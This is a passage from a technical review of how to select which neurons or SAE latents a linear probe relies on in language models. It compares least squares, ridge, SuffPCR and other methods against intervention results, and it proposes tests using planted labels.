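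However, removing a whole group doesn't show which of its neurons are responsible for the effect, and some may only be correlated with the others. Shilov and colleagues could test every subset of a group of six neurons because there are only 64. A group of 50 neurons has about $10^{15}$ subsets, so a researcher would have to test a small selection.

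## Does the network use the variables that a probe selects?

A probe can give weight to parts of the activations that the network never uses. How often this happens depends partly on the method used to fit the probe. We can see why by calculating the weight that each method gives to each principal direction.

### The weight on one direction

Suppose the activations and the target have average zero. Along one principal direction, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the activations and $c$ their covariance with the target. Positions along different principal directions are uncorrelated, so the squared error splits into a separate problem for each direction. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and $n$ examples, the part of the average loss that depends on the weight $w$ is

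$$\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\right)w^2 - 2cw, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$, so its weight is $c/\sigma^2$. Principal component regression gives the same weight as least squares to the first $d$ directions and zero to the rest. (For SuffPCR this is approximate, because its sparse directions may be slightly correlated.)

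Emneby and colleagues use the ridge formula to explain why least-squares probes go wrong. If a direction is unrelated to the target, $c$ is zero in the population, but in a sample it is typically about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Least squares divides this by $\sigma^2$, which gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, so the weight is larger when the activations vary less along the direction.

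Suppose there are 8,000 examples, a target with variance 1, and two directions. The inert direction, which the network doesn't use, has variance 0.0001 and would have a covariance of about 0.00011 with the target by chance. The real direction has variance 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 1.

| Method | Weight on inert direction | Weight on real direction |
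|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.00009 | 0.19 |
| Principal component regression that keeps only the real direction | 0 | 0.25 |

The least-squares probe still predicts well because its large weight on the inert direction multiplies a tiny activation, which contributes only about 0.01 per cent of the target's variance to the predictions. But an intervention along the probe's direction will mostly fail. If we swap the component along that direction between two inputs, the share of the difference that reaches the real direction equals the real direction's share of the squared weights, which is $0.25^2/(0.25^2 + 1.12^2)$, or about 5 per cent. With 100 inert directions like this one, the share would be 0.05 per cent. For the ridge probe, the share is almost 100 per cent.

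### Two networks

Emneby and colleagues tested this prediction on two networks. One was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each hidden state. These three probabilities are the concept, and their correct effect on the output is known exactly. They fitted probes to every sequence of one to eight symbols.

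The other was Llama-2-7B, with birth year as the concept and 8,000 prompts about named people born between 1900 and 1999. In layer 8, where interventions worked best, the researchers swapped components between people as described earlier. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent so that swapping components along it gives the right output. They used DAS as the causal reference because it was trained on the effects of interventions rather than on decoding the concept.

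| Network and method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
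| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes had the lowest decoding errors and the worst intervention losses. On Llama, their loss of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes were fitted only to decode the concept, but they were close to the directions that DAS learned from interventions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always within 3° of a right angle, so an angle of 26° is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

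Held-out accuracy would have revealed the problem on Llama. When the researchers trained on 80 per cent of the prompts, the least-squares error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge error was 0.27 and 0.28. Ordinary overfitting explains the size of the least-squares gap. With 6,400 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, the held-out error should be about $(6400/(6400-4096))^2 \approx 7.7$ times the training error, and it was 7.6 times.

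On the small transformer, held-out accuracy did not predict whether interventions would work. The least-squares probe had a held-out error of 0.0004, against 0.005 for ridge, but interventions along its directions did almost nothing. Sampling noise can't be the reason in the main experiment, because the data included every sequence. Emneby and colleagues leave open where the small covariances come from. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 92 per cent of the squared weights, and a variance that small may reflect rounding in the computer's arithmetic more than anything the network represents.

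They also checked whether the Llama probe's weight fell on inert directions. Of the 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Many inert directions might still have an effect together, so they used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 directions with the largest least-squares weights. It found none that changed the output.

The positive result for ridge is more limited. The researchers chose the penalty from about a dozen values by intervention loss, so the ridge probe used some causal information. They studied one concept in one language model, and their theory covers numerical targets rather than yes-or-no labels. They note that the theory shows least squares is prone to a particular mistake but doesn't show that ridge will find what the network uses.

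Control over the output was also far from complete. In Llama, the typical error after a swap fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. If all ten decades were equally common, always predicting the average would give an error of 2.9. Some of the remaining error may come from birth years that the model gets wrong even without a swap, because the researchers compared its answers with people's true birth years.

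### Dropping quiet directions, and losing useful ones

These results favour principal component regression over least squares, because principal component regression gives no weight to directions with little variance. Ridge also reduces the weight on these directions, but gradually, shrinking it more as the variance falls. With the penalty that worked best on Llama, $\lambda/n$ was 1.25, so ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by 0.76 on a direction of variance 4, by 0.5 on one of variance 1.25, and by 0.00008 on one of variance 0.0001. This is roughly equivalent to a principal component regression that keeps every direction with a variance above about 1.25.

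Principal component regression may need many components to capture the direction that a ridge probe uses. In Llama, the top principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge probe's direction, so that component received at most 0.015 per cent of the probe's squared weight. A regression with $d = 1$ would keep the top component and discard nearly everything the ridge probe used. The study doesn't report how many components have variances between these two values, so we can't say how large $d$ would need to be, but the three dimensions that SuffPCR used for the cancer data could easily be too few.

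A high-variance direction that is unrelated to the concept does little direct harm in ordinary principal component regression, because its covariance with the target is close to zero and so is its weight. However, it takes up one of the $d$ places for components, and in SuffPCR its variables also stay selected. Standardising the variables first would change the ranking of the directions, though groups of coordinates that share massive activations could still rank highest.

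A larger $d$ also makes the subspace harder to estimate, as in Pythia-160M. If the last direction kept has a variance of about 4, the factor $\ell_1/\delta$ is more than 6,000 before standardising. Ridge avoids this difficulty because it does not require choosing $d$.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Most probes classify, and a study of classifiers found a similar conflict between decoding and intervention. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class. The family is

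$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta.$$

Along each principal direction of $\Sigma_W$, the weight is the difference in means divided by the sum of the variance and $\lambda$, as in the ridge formula. When $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ corrects for correlations between the variables. As $\lambda$ grows, $w_\lambda$ approaches the plain mean difference, which does not correct for them.

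They used each direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations. To compare steering fairly, they scaled the directions so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

For truthfulness and sentiment, detection worked best when $\lambda$ was around one to three times the average within-class variance, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98. The plain mean difference had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did.

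The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But this gain disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers fitted and steered on the same kind of text. The best setting for steering therefore seems to vary, but it was consistently closer to the mean difference than the best setting for detection was. Choosing a penalty by accuracy would have missed the best setting for steering in all six cases.

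This complicates the earlier case against marginal screening, which ranks variables by their entries in the mean difference. Ignoring correlations is a weakness when predicting the label, but a direction that mostly ignores them seems to work better for changing what the model does.

### Variables that cancel noise

There is a good explanation for this in a paper about brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, ask us to imagine two sensors. The first records a signal $s$ that we care about plus a disturbance $u$, such as a heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance:

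$$x_1 = s + u, \qquad x_2 = u.$$

The best linear probe for $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$. It gives both sensors weights of the same size, although the second contains none of the signal, because subtracting the second cancels noise in the first.

A variable that has almost no correlation with the label can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first of two variables, but noise makes the variables correlated. The optimal classifier gives the second variable twice the weight of the first, although the second has almost no correlation with the label. The first variable alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, while the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92.

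Haufe and colleagues distinguish a probe's weights from its activation pattern, which shows how strongly each variable reflects what the probe extracts. For a probe with weights $w$ and variables with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

If $s$ has variance 1 and $u$ has variance 9, then $\Sigma w = (10 - 9,\; 9 - 9) = (1, 0)$, which correctly shows that only the first sensor contains the signal. For any least-squares probe, $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Phi$, so the pattern is proportional to $\Phi$, the covariance of each variable with the outcome, which marginal screening also uses. For a classifier, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means.

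Their simulations had 64 sensors, a signal that reached two corners of the grid, and a stronger disturbance that reached one of those corners and a third corner. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and a squared penalty to 0.76, while the calculated patterns reached 0.96 or more. All the probes gave large weights to the corner that contained only the disturbance, and these weights were stable across data sets, so refitting a probe on new samples would not have revealed the error.

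They conclude that regularisation, including sparsity, doesn't make weights interpretable. This is right for sparsity, since a sparse probe may need the sensor that cancels the noise. But a squared penalty helps in their own results, because the ridge formula makes the weights become proportional to $c$ as $\lambda$ grows, so they approach the pattern.

This argument applies to variables that screening misses and SuffPCR is praised for finding, such as $x_1$ in the two-factor example. Ding and colleagues point out that a variable may be predictive only in the presence of others. Such a variable has zero covariance with the outcome, so its activation pattern is zero. In a linear model with normal data, it is independent of the outcome and helps prediction only by correcting the other variables.

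Leaving the variable out makes predictions worse, as the main SuffPCR simulation showed. But the variable could mislead a biologist choosing genes to study, because a gene that only tracked a laboratory artefact could receive a nonzero coefficient in this way.

SuffPCR doesn't always use noise cancellation, though. In the sensor example, the two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.95. The direction that subtracts one from the other has a variance of 0.05, so SuffPCR with $d = 1$ drops it and gives the two sensors equal positive weights. Their sum explains less than 3 per cent of the variance in $s$, while the first sensor alone explains 10 per cent. SuffPCR therefore loses the cancellation and most of the accuracy, but still selects the second sensor. With about 20 copies of each sensor, the subtracting direction would have more variance than an unrelated column, and SuffPCR with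 a larger $d$ could use it.

Neural networks differ from brain recordings in that a network's later layers also have to extract signals from noisy variables, so they may need to cancel noise as the probe does. Suppose one network computes its output from $x_1 - x_2$ and another from $x_1$ alone. Both could have the same activations and labels, and therefore the same probe and pattern, but changing $x_2$ would alter only the first network's output. A pattern of zero shows that a variable doesn't reflect the concept, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses that variable.

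### Correlated concepts

The probe may also select a variable because it represents a different concept that tends to occur with the one we want. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this with artificially generated English sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They increased the correlation between pairs of labels, such as positive sentiment and science, in the training data until the labels in each pair always occurred together. They then tested probes and SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

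Probes kept their accuracy up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond that, but they still outperformed SAEs up to about 0.9. A probe can separate two correlated concepts as long as some examples have one without the other. If two balanced yes-or-no concepts have a correlation of 0.9, 5 per cent of examples have one without the other.

SuffPCR is probably more vulnerable, because it forms its groups before it sees the labels. Suppose each of two concepts has its own group of ten near-identical neurons, and the concepts have a correlation of $\rho$. After standardisation, the variance is $10(1+\rho)$ for the sum of the two groups and $10(1-\rho)$ for the difference. At $\rho = 0.5$ these are 15 and 5, so SuffPCR can keep both directions and separate the concepts. At $\rho = 0.9$ they are 19 and 1, and the difference has no more variance than a single unrelated neuron. SuffPCR with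 a small $d$ would then give both groups the same weight. Its accuracy would still be high, because the sum explains 95 per cent of the variance in either concept.

Mueller and colleagues also found that most SAE latents responded to only one of the concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. Sparse probes generally needed about ten latents before their accuracy levelled off. A probe with one or two latents would therefore have selected latents specific to its concept but missed others that also responded to it.

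These latents were much less selective when the researchers used them to steer the model. For each concept, they took the latent most correlated with it, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the final layer to measure how every concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the unrelated ones. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation in the training data. A score of 0.3 for positive sentiment would mean that the eight unrelated concepts each changed, on average, by about 40 per cent as much as sentiment did.

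Steering with two latents at once had almost exactly the effect of adding up their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so the side effects came from the individual latents rather than from interactions between them. The study covers only a few concepts and simple sentences, and it steers at five times the maximum activation, which is very strong, so the side effects may be smaller in gentler tests. Still, it shows that a latent can detect one concept specifically and yet change more than that concept when used for steering.

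### Probes trained without the concept

Correlated concepts can also mislead image probes. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects, such as cars and horses, on activations from the image classifier ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe misclassified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without the object.

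The second probe was trained without the object, but it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the original probe and 50 per cent for guessing. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from things that tend to accompany the object, such as roads for cars.

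This may overstate the problem. The researchers chose the second probe's training images because they scored highly on the first probe, so the two probes were bound to be somewhat similar. A picture of a cow might also partly activate a genuine horse direction, so a probe trained on such pictures could find that direction without having been trained on any horses. A separate test showed that the probe had captured something about dogs. Moving activations along its dog direction increased the scores of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes.

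Their probes also had no penalty and far more variables than examples, which makes chance covariances a serious problem. But the covariance between roads and cars is real, so neither a larger sample nor dropping low-variance directions would remove the error it causes. Removing that error would require images of cars without roads and roads without cars.

### What an intervention can and cannot show

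All this makes interventions look like the natural way to decide which variables on a list matter. They can mislead too, in both directions.

A variable may matter to the network without affecting the output that the researcher measures. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that approximate what an MLP computes, to trace which latents contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the latents that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 but never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token always changed it and barely affected the score.

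Part of this contrast arises because they excluded latents that contributed to both. Removing those shared latents lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next token in 38 per cent of cases. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own latents changed the next token in 25 per cent of cases. A model could also detect toxic text and use that information several words later, which a test of the next token would miss.

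Failed steering is also weak evidence that a network doesn't use a variable. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined a direction linked to errors in medical language models. Erasing the direction reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the models seem to depend on it, but pushing activations along it didn't correct the errors. The paper attributes this to the direction being entangled with other computation needed for the task. Redundant neurons can also hide a variable's role when a researcher removes only one of them.

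Other interventions produce effects that would never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can also activate normally dormant pathways, and the output may then seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by copying only values that the same component took for another real person, though one person's component combined with the rest of another person's activations could still be unusual.

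Methods that learn where to intervene can also select a part of the activation that changes the output more when copied than the entire activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, noticed that this often happens with DAS. In one published example, a single sentiment direction had 109.8 per cent of the effect of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the rest has an effect of $-2$, the whole has an effect of 1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and training that always rewards a larger effect will favour such parts.

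Changing the objective to a squared error with a fixed target removed most of the excess. Emneby and colleagues trained DAS this way, with the other person's decade as the target, so their causal reference is probably less affected than most. It would be useful to add copying the whole activation to their comparison, to show how much of the remaining loss comes from the choice of direction.

Suppose we take the earlier network that computes its output from $x_1 - x_2$ and copy only $x_1$ from another input, because $x_1$ is the variable that contains the signal. The output then changes by the difference in $s$ plus the difference in $u$, and with the variances used above, nine tenths of the variance in that change comes from the disturbance $u$. If we copy both variables, the disturbance cancels and the output changes by exactly the difference in $s$. For a network like this, a list with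 both variables, such as SuffPCR would give, makes a much better test than a list with only $x_1$.

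## How could the method be adapted to activations, and what would test it?

SuffPCR selects variables by how they vary together, before it uses the labels, and most of its likely failures on activations come from this design. Researchers could measure the variation on different data, use the labels earlier, or choose settings based on the results of interventions, but each change gives up some of the method's guarantees.

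### Changing the covariance matrix

Deleting the tokens that carry massive activations is the simplest way to keep those activations out of the leading component, but the theorems then cover only ordinary tokens. Deleting only the massive coordinates avoids this limit but may leave shifts in the other coordinates.

Projecting out the leading component $v$ can make the probe depend on neurons that were not selected. A probe with weights $w$ on the cleaned activations is the same as a probe with weights $w - v(v^\top w)$ on the raw ones. If $v$ involves every neuron, the probe usually does too, and its score can no longer be computed from 50 neurons alone. It is safer to use the cleaned covariance matrix only to choose neurons and then fit the weights to their raw activations, though neither theorem covers that version. This could greatly reduce the data needed, because in layer 6 of Pythia-160M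 it would remove the roughly 18,000-fold increase required to keep a second component.

When labels are scarce, the subspace can be estimated from unlabelled text. With $d = 5$, $s = 50$ and $p = 14{,}336$ neurons, the subspace term in Theorem 1, $s^2\log p/n$, is about 120 for 200 labelled examples alone, which is too large to be useful. Using a million unlabelled tokens reduces it to 0.024, about the same as the $d/n$ term for the 200 labels, which is 0.025. These figures ignore constants and the dependence between tokens. The approach also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same population.

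*StablePCA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weakens that assumption. Given data from several sources, it looks for the subspace that captures the most variance in whichever source it fits worst. Suppose one direction has variance 10 in Wikipedia text and 0.1 in computer code, while another has variance 2 in both. PCA on an equal mixture picks the first direction and StablePCA picks the second. StablePCA optimises over the Fantope, as FPS does, so one could add a sparsity penalty, but its theorems don't cover that combination. StablePCA would probably also keep massive activations, since they can dominate in every kind of text.

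None of this makes the leading directions relate to the concept. Paired prompts might. Suppose a researcher writes pairs that differ only in one concept, such as the tense of a verb, and subtracts the activations. If the concept shifts the activations by $a$, the average of each difference times its own transpose is

$$aa^\top + 2\Sigma_e,$$

where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance of whatever else varies between the two prompts. Topic, position and massive activations mostly cancel, so $a$ can become the leading direction even if it explains little of the variance in ordinary text.

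SuffPCR's usual standardisation subtracts each column's mean, which would remove $a$ and leave only the noise. To avoid this, the researcher has to skip the subtraction or reverse the sign of a random half of the differences.

In the two-sensor example, $x_1 = s + u$ and $x_2 = u$. If the two prompts in a pair have different signals but the same disturbance, only $x_1$ changes, so the paired version of the method selects $x_1$ alone. That is the wrong support for predicting $s$ in ordinary data, which takes both sensors, but $x_1$ is the right variable to intervene on. If the network computes $x_1 - x_2$, copying $x_1$ from the other prompt changes the output by exactly the difference in $s$, because $u$ is the same in both. With $d = 1$, though, the method is close to a sparse mean difference, so it would have to beat plain screening on the same pairs to justify the extra work.

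### Letting labels influence the components

Clean pairs are hard to write for many concepts. A milder option is to use ordinary labels to choose among the components without changing them. Witten and Tibshirani (2008), in *Testing Significance of Features by Lassoed Principal Components*, score each gene by its own relationship with the outcome, then regress those scores on the principal components with an L1 penalty. In one simulation, seven blocks of 100 irrelevant genes dominated the variance. Using the first five components worked very badly, whereas the penalty kept only components related to the outcome. SuffPCR could similarly keep many dimensions and penalise $\gamma$, but this would remove an irrelevant group only if the group had its own component.

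Sparse principal covariates regression goes further and, like Kawano's one-stage method, lets the labels shape the directions. Van Deun, Crompvoets and Ceulemans (2018), in *Obtaining insights from high-dimensional data*, choose components that maximise

$$\alpha R_X^2 + (1-\alpha)R_Y^2,$$

minus penalties on the weights. $R_X^2$ is the share of variance the components explain in the variables, and $R_Y^2$ is the share they explain in the outcome. In simulations with 100 examples and 200 variables, the method recovered the true components better than sparse principal component regression in all 27 conditions, but it predicted better in only a few. The best of the three values of $\alpha$ they tried was 0.99, so a little supervision was enough.

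The label might not influence the score enough when the method is applied to activations. At $\alpha = 0.99$, a direction that explains half the variance in the label but almost none in the activations scores 0.005. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the second principal component explains 0.69 per cent of the activation variance and would score 0.0068. The direction would rank below that component, though above every component that explains less than about 0.5 per cent.

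The principal components lasso, from *Principal component-guided sparse regression* (Tay, Friedman and Tibshirani, 2018), adds a second penalty to the lasso. This penalty is zero for weight on the first principal direction, and for every other direction it is proportional to the gap between that direction's variance and the first one's. In the Pythia layer, massive activations would make the penalty almost the same for the second direction as for the last, so the method would act like an elastic net that exempts the one direction known to be useless. If that component were removed first, the penalty would again favour higher-variance directions. Tay and colleagues prove smaller error bounds than the lasso's when the coefficients line up with the first component, but they don't prove support recovery. When the signal lay in low-variance directions, cross-validation often switched the extra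 penalty off, which left an ordinary lasso.

Talbot, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Principal Component Regression via Variational Inference*, designed their method with intervention in mind, because neuroscientists use such models to choose where to stimulate a brain. The method fits a factor model to the data and adds a reward, with adjustable strength, for factors that predict the outcome. In their simulation, a weak factor that affected 40 of 440 variables determined the outcome. They picked ten variables at random from the 50 with the largest loadings and raised each by 1. This moved the outcome by 0.89 on average, compared with 0.18 when ordinary principal component regression supplied the loadings. The simulation assumes that the variables cause the outcome, so it tests whether the method finds predictive variables when those are also the causal ones. The loadings also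 aren't sparse. Talbot adds, in *Discovering Interpretable Omic Networks with gPCR*, that the reward has no effect below a critical strength, and the model then behaves like PCA.

All these forms of supervision can bring back the inert, low-variance directions that misled least squares in Llama-2-7B. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 examples, some combination of coordinates will explain about half the variance in a random target by chance. The formula with $\alpha$ would reward that combination as much as a real direction with an $R_Y^2$ of 0.5. Sparsity penalties reduce the risk, but the list would then depend on noisy labels.

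### Choosing d by intervention

Held-out accuracy was a poor guide for choosing the ridge penalty, and it may be just as poor for choosing $d$. A researcher could instead fit the probe for several values of $d$, intervene along each direction on validation prompts, and keep the value whose interventions work best.

Running every intervention would be slow, but gradients can approximate the effects with less computation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines the attribution of an intervention as the change it makes to the activations multiplied by the gradient of the output, averaged over prompts. The gradients take one backward pass per prompt and can be reused for every candidate $d$. Guo, Li and Chen tested this on SAE latents in four language models. When they removed one latent at a time, the gradient predicted the direction of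 the change in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases with any effect, while a linear probe's coefficients did so in 17 to 35 per cent. The approximation held for small steps but failed for most latents at five times their maximum activation, so the final choice of $d$ still needs real interventions.

Guo and colleagues also prove that, without further restrictions on the network, no statistic computed from activations and outputs alone can determine the effect of an edit that moves outside the observed variation. A method that chooses $d$ by intervention therefore uses information that isn't available to SuffPCR. Such a method is no longer purely a probe, and the theorems don't cover the choice of $d$ because they treat it as given. The researcher also needs to report results on prompts that weren't used to choose $d$.

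### Memory at network size

At double precision, a covariance matrix takes 1.6 GB of memory for 14,336 neurons, 34 GB for 65,536 latents and 8 TB for a million. FPS also needs three working matrices of the same size, which brings the totals to about 6.6 GB, 137 GB and 32 TB. One layer of neurons fits on an ordinary workstation, a medium-sized SAE needs a large server, and a million latents are impractical without a shortcut.

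An exact shortcut reduces the memory FPS needs when the variables fall into separate clusters, with every correlation between clusters at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. Setting every entry of $H$ between clusters to zero keeps $H$ inside the Fantope and can't lower the FPS objective, because each of those entries contributed at most zero. The algorithm therefore needs to store only the blocks within clusters. For a million latents in a thousand equal clusters, each matrix would take 8 GB instead of 8 TB. The shortcut fails if a weak correlation shared by all the variables exceeds $\lambda$ and joins them into one cluster.

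The supervised methods avoid the full matrix. Each step of Talbot and colleagues' method takes time proportional to $L^2p$, where $L$ is the number of factors. Tay and colleagues' method decomposes the data table instead. With 2,000 examples and 10,000 variables, the decomposition took 107 of the 120 seconds needed.

### Methods that make other promises

Knockoffs limit false discoveries. For each variable, the researcher generates a fake copy with the same correlations to the other variables but no information about the label beyond what the real variables contain. A lasso then sees both sets, and each real variable must beat its copy. Let $W_j$ be the absolute weight of variable $j$ minus that of its copy. The method selects every variable with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

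$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

On average, at most a fraction $q$ of the selected variables are then false positives. The guarantee requires the joint distribution of the variables, but not the irrepresentable condition or a sparse subspace.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a sentiment task in Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of 32,768 latents with the largest average activation and selected 129 of them at $q = 0.1$. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent of the 512 carry no relevant signal, but the method limits only false inclusions, so some of them may still carry relevant signal. It is also doubtful that the limit on false inclusions holds here, because the knockoff copies were drawn from a normal distribution and are almost never exactly zero, while one of the top ten latents is active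 on only 5 per cent of inputs.

Correlation is a problem for knockoffs too. In Enkhbayar's construction, if even one pair of standardised variables has a correlation of 0.99, every variable has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its own copy, and the method can hardly distinguish real variables from their copies. The formula also means that at $q = 0.1$ the method must select at least ten variables or none, so it could never return a five-neuron probe.

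Stability selection refits a sparse method on many random subsets of the data and keeps the variables that are selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the fits. If each fit selects $q$ of $p$ variables on average (a different $q$ from the one above), the expected number of false selections is at most $q^2/((2\pi - 1)p)$. With $\pi = 0.9$ and 14,336 neurons, this bound is at most one if each fit selects no more than 107 neurons on average. The proof assumes that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected, which is implausible when neurons are correlated.

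Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used a similar rule on BERT, an older language model. They fitted L1 probes on 9,216 coordinates from twelve layers to separate AI-written from human text, and kept the coordinates selected in at least 80 per cent of 15 fits. This left 45 to 62 coordinates for each of six AI text generators. With their numbers, the formula gives a bound of 0.6 to 1.3 false selections, but its proof assumes random halves of the data. Any two of their training sets shared at least about three quarters of their examples, which makes selections look more stable than they are.

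Stability selection can miss a whole group of neurons that are near-copies of each other. If the lasso picks one of ten near-copies at random in each fit, each is selected in about 10 per cent of fits and none reaches the 80 per cent threshold. Clustering the neurons first and averaging each cluster would solve this. Averaging ten neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.24 raises the share of variance that comes from their common factor from 24 to 76 per cent. The researcher can then run the lasso, knockoffs or stability selection on the averages. Unlike SuffPCR, this approach isn't limited to $d$ groups and doesn't put small groups at a disadvantage. But any guarantee applies to clusters rather than neurons, and the researcher still has to decide where one cluster ends.

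The stability of the SAE itself can also be tested, separately from that of the selection. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a protein model, latents that reappeared when the SAE was retrained were about twice as likely to match a known concept. A simpler measure that needs only one SAE predicted these matches at least as well.

Univariate-guided regression uses marginal screening to guide the fit rather than to discard variables beforehand. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) first regress the outcome on each variable alone. They then fit a lasso that requires each variable's weight to have the same sign as its single-variable coefficient and gives lighter penalties to variables with larger coefficients. On car price data, two fits to different random splits typically shared over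 80 per cent of their variables, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary lasso.

Their support recovery theorem replaces the irrepresentable condition with two others. Each relevant variable's coefficient must have the same sign in a single-variable regression as in the full model, and irrelevant variables must have small single-variable coefficients. The earlier example with $y = x_1 + x_2$ violates the second condition, because the irrelevant $x_3$ has the largest single-variable coefficient, 1.2. It therefore gets the lightest penalty, and for small $\lambda$ its weight is $1.31\lambda$, nearly double the lasso's $0.71\lambda$. A variable that only cancels noise violates the first condition and drops out, which may suit a researcher who wants only variables that reflect the concept.

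*Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to over a million genetic variants and matched the lasso's accuracy with about 40 per cent fewer variables. The main obstacle was an extra table of single-variable predictions that could exceed 1,500 GB. For 10,000 labelled examples and 14,336 neurons, that table would take about 1 GB.

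### Planting the answer

The easiest test uses real activations and synthetic labels. The researcher picks some neurons, sets the label to a weighted sum of their activations plus noise, and checks which neurons each method selects. This way, the researcher knows the correct neurons, and the data keeps the correlations and heavy tails of real activations. The researcher scores each method on precision, the share of selected neurons that are correct, and recall, the share of correct neurons that are selected.

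The choice of neurons largely determines which method does better. Suppose a layer contains three groups of ten near-identical neurons that can't be told apart in the sample, along with many uncorrelated neurons. If SuffPCR keeps whole groups and the lasso keeps one neuron from each, the expected scores are as follows.

| Label depends on | SuffPCR: precision, recall | Lasso: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
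| All 30 grouped neurons | 100%, 100% | 100%, 10% |
| One neuron from each group | 10%, 100% | 10%, 10% |
| Three uncorrelated neurons | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

A fair test needs all three designs, and should repeat the first with groups whose average correlation ranges from about 0.1 to 0.9. As correlation increases, SuffPCR's recall should rise and the lasso's should fall. The most informative results will be those near 0.24, the correlation for neurons that share a semantic role. If the elastic net, or clustering followed by the lasso, does as well as SuffPCR at that level, the sparse subspace adds nothing. The test should also include yes-or-no labels and shuffled labels. With fixed settings, shuffling the labels can't change which neurons SuffPCR selects, but the weights it gives them should fall close to zero.

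### From planted labels to the network's output

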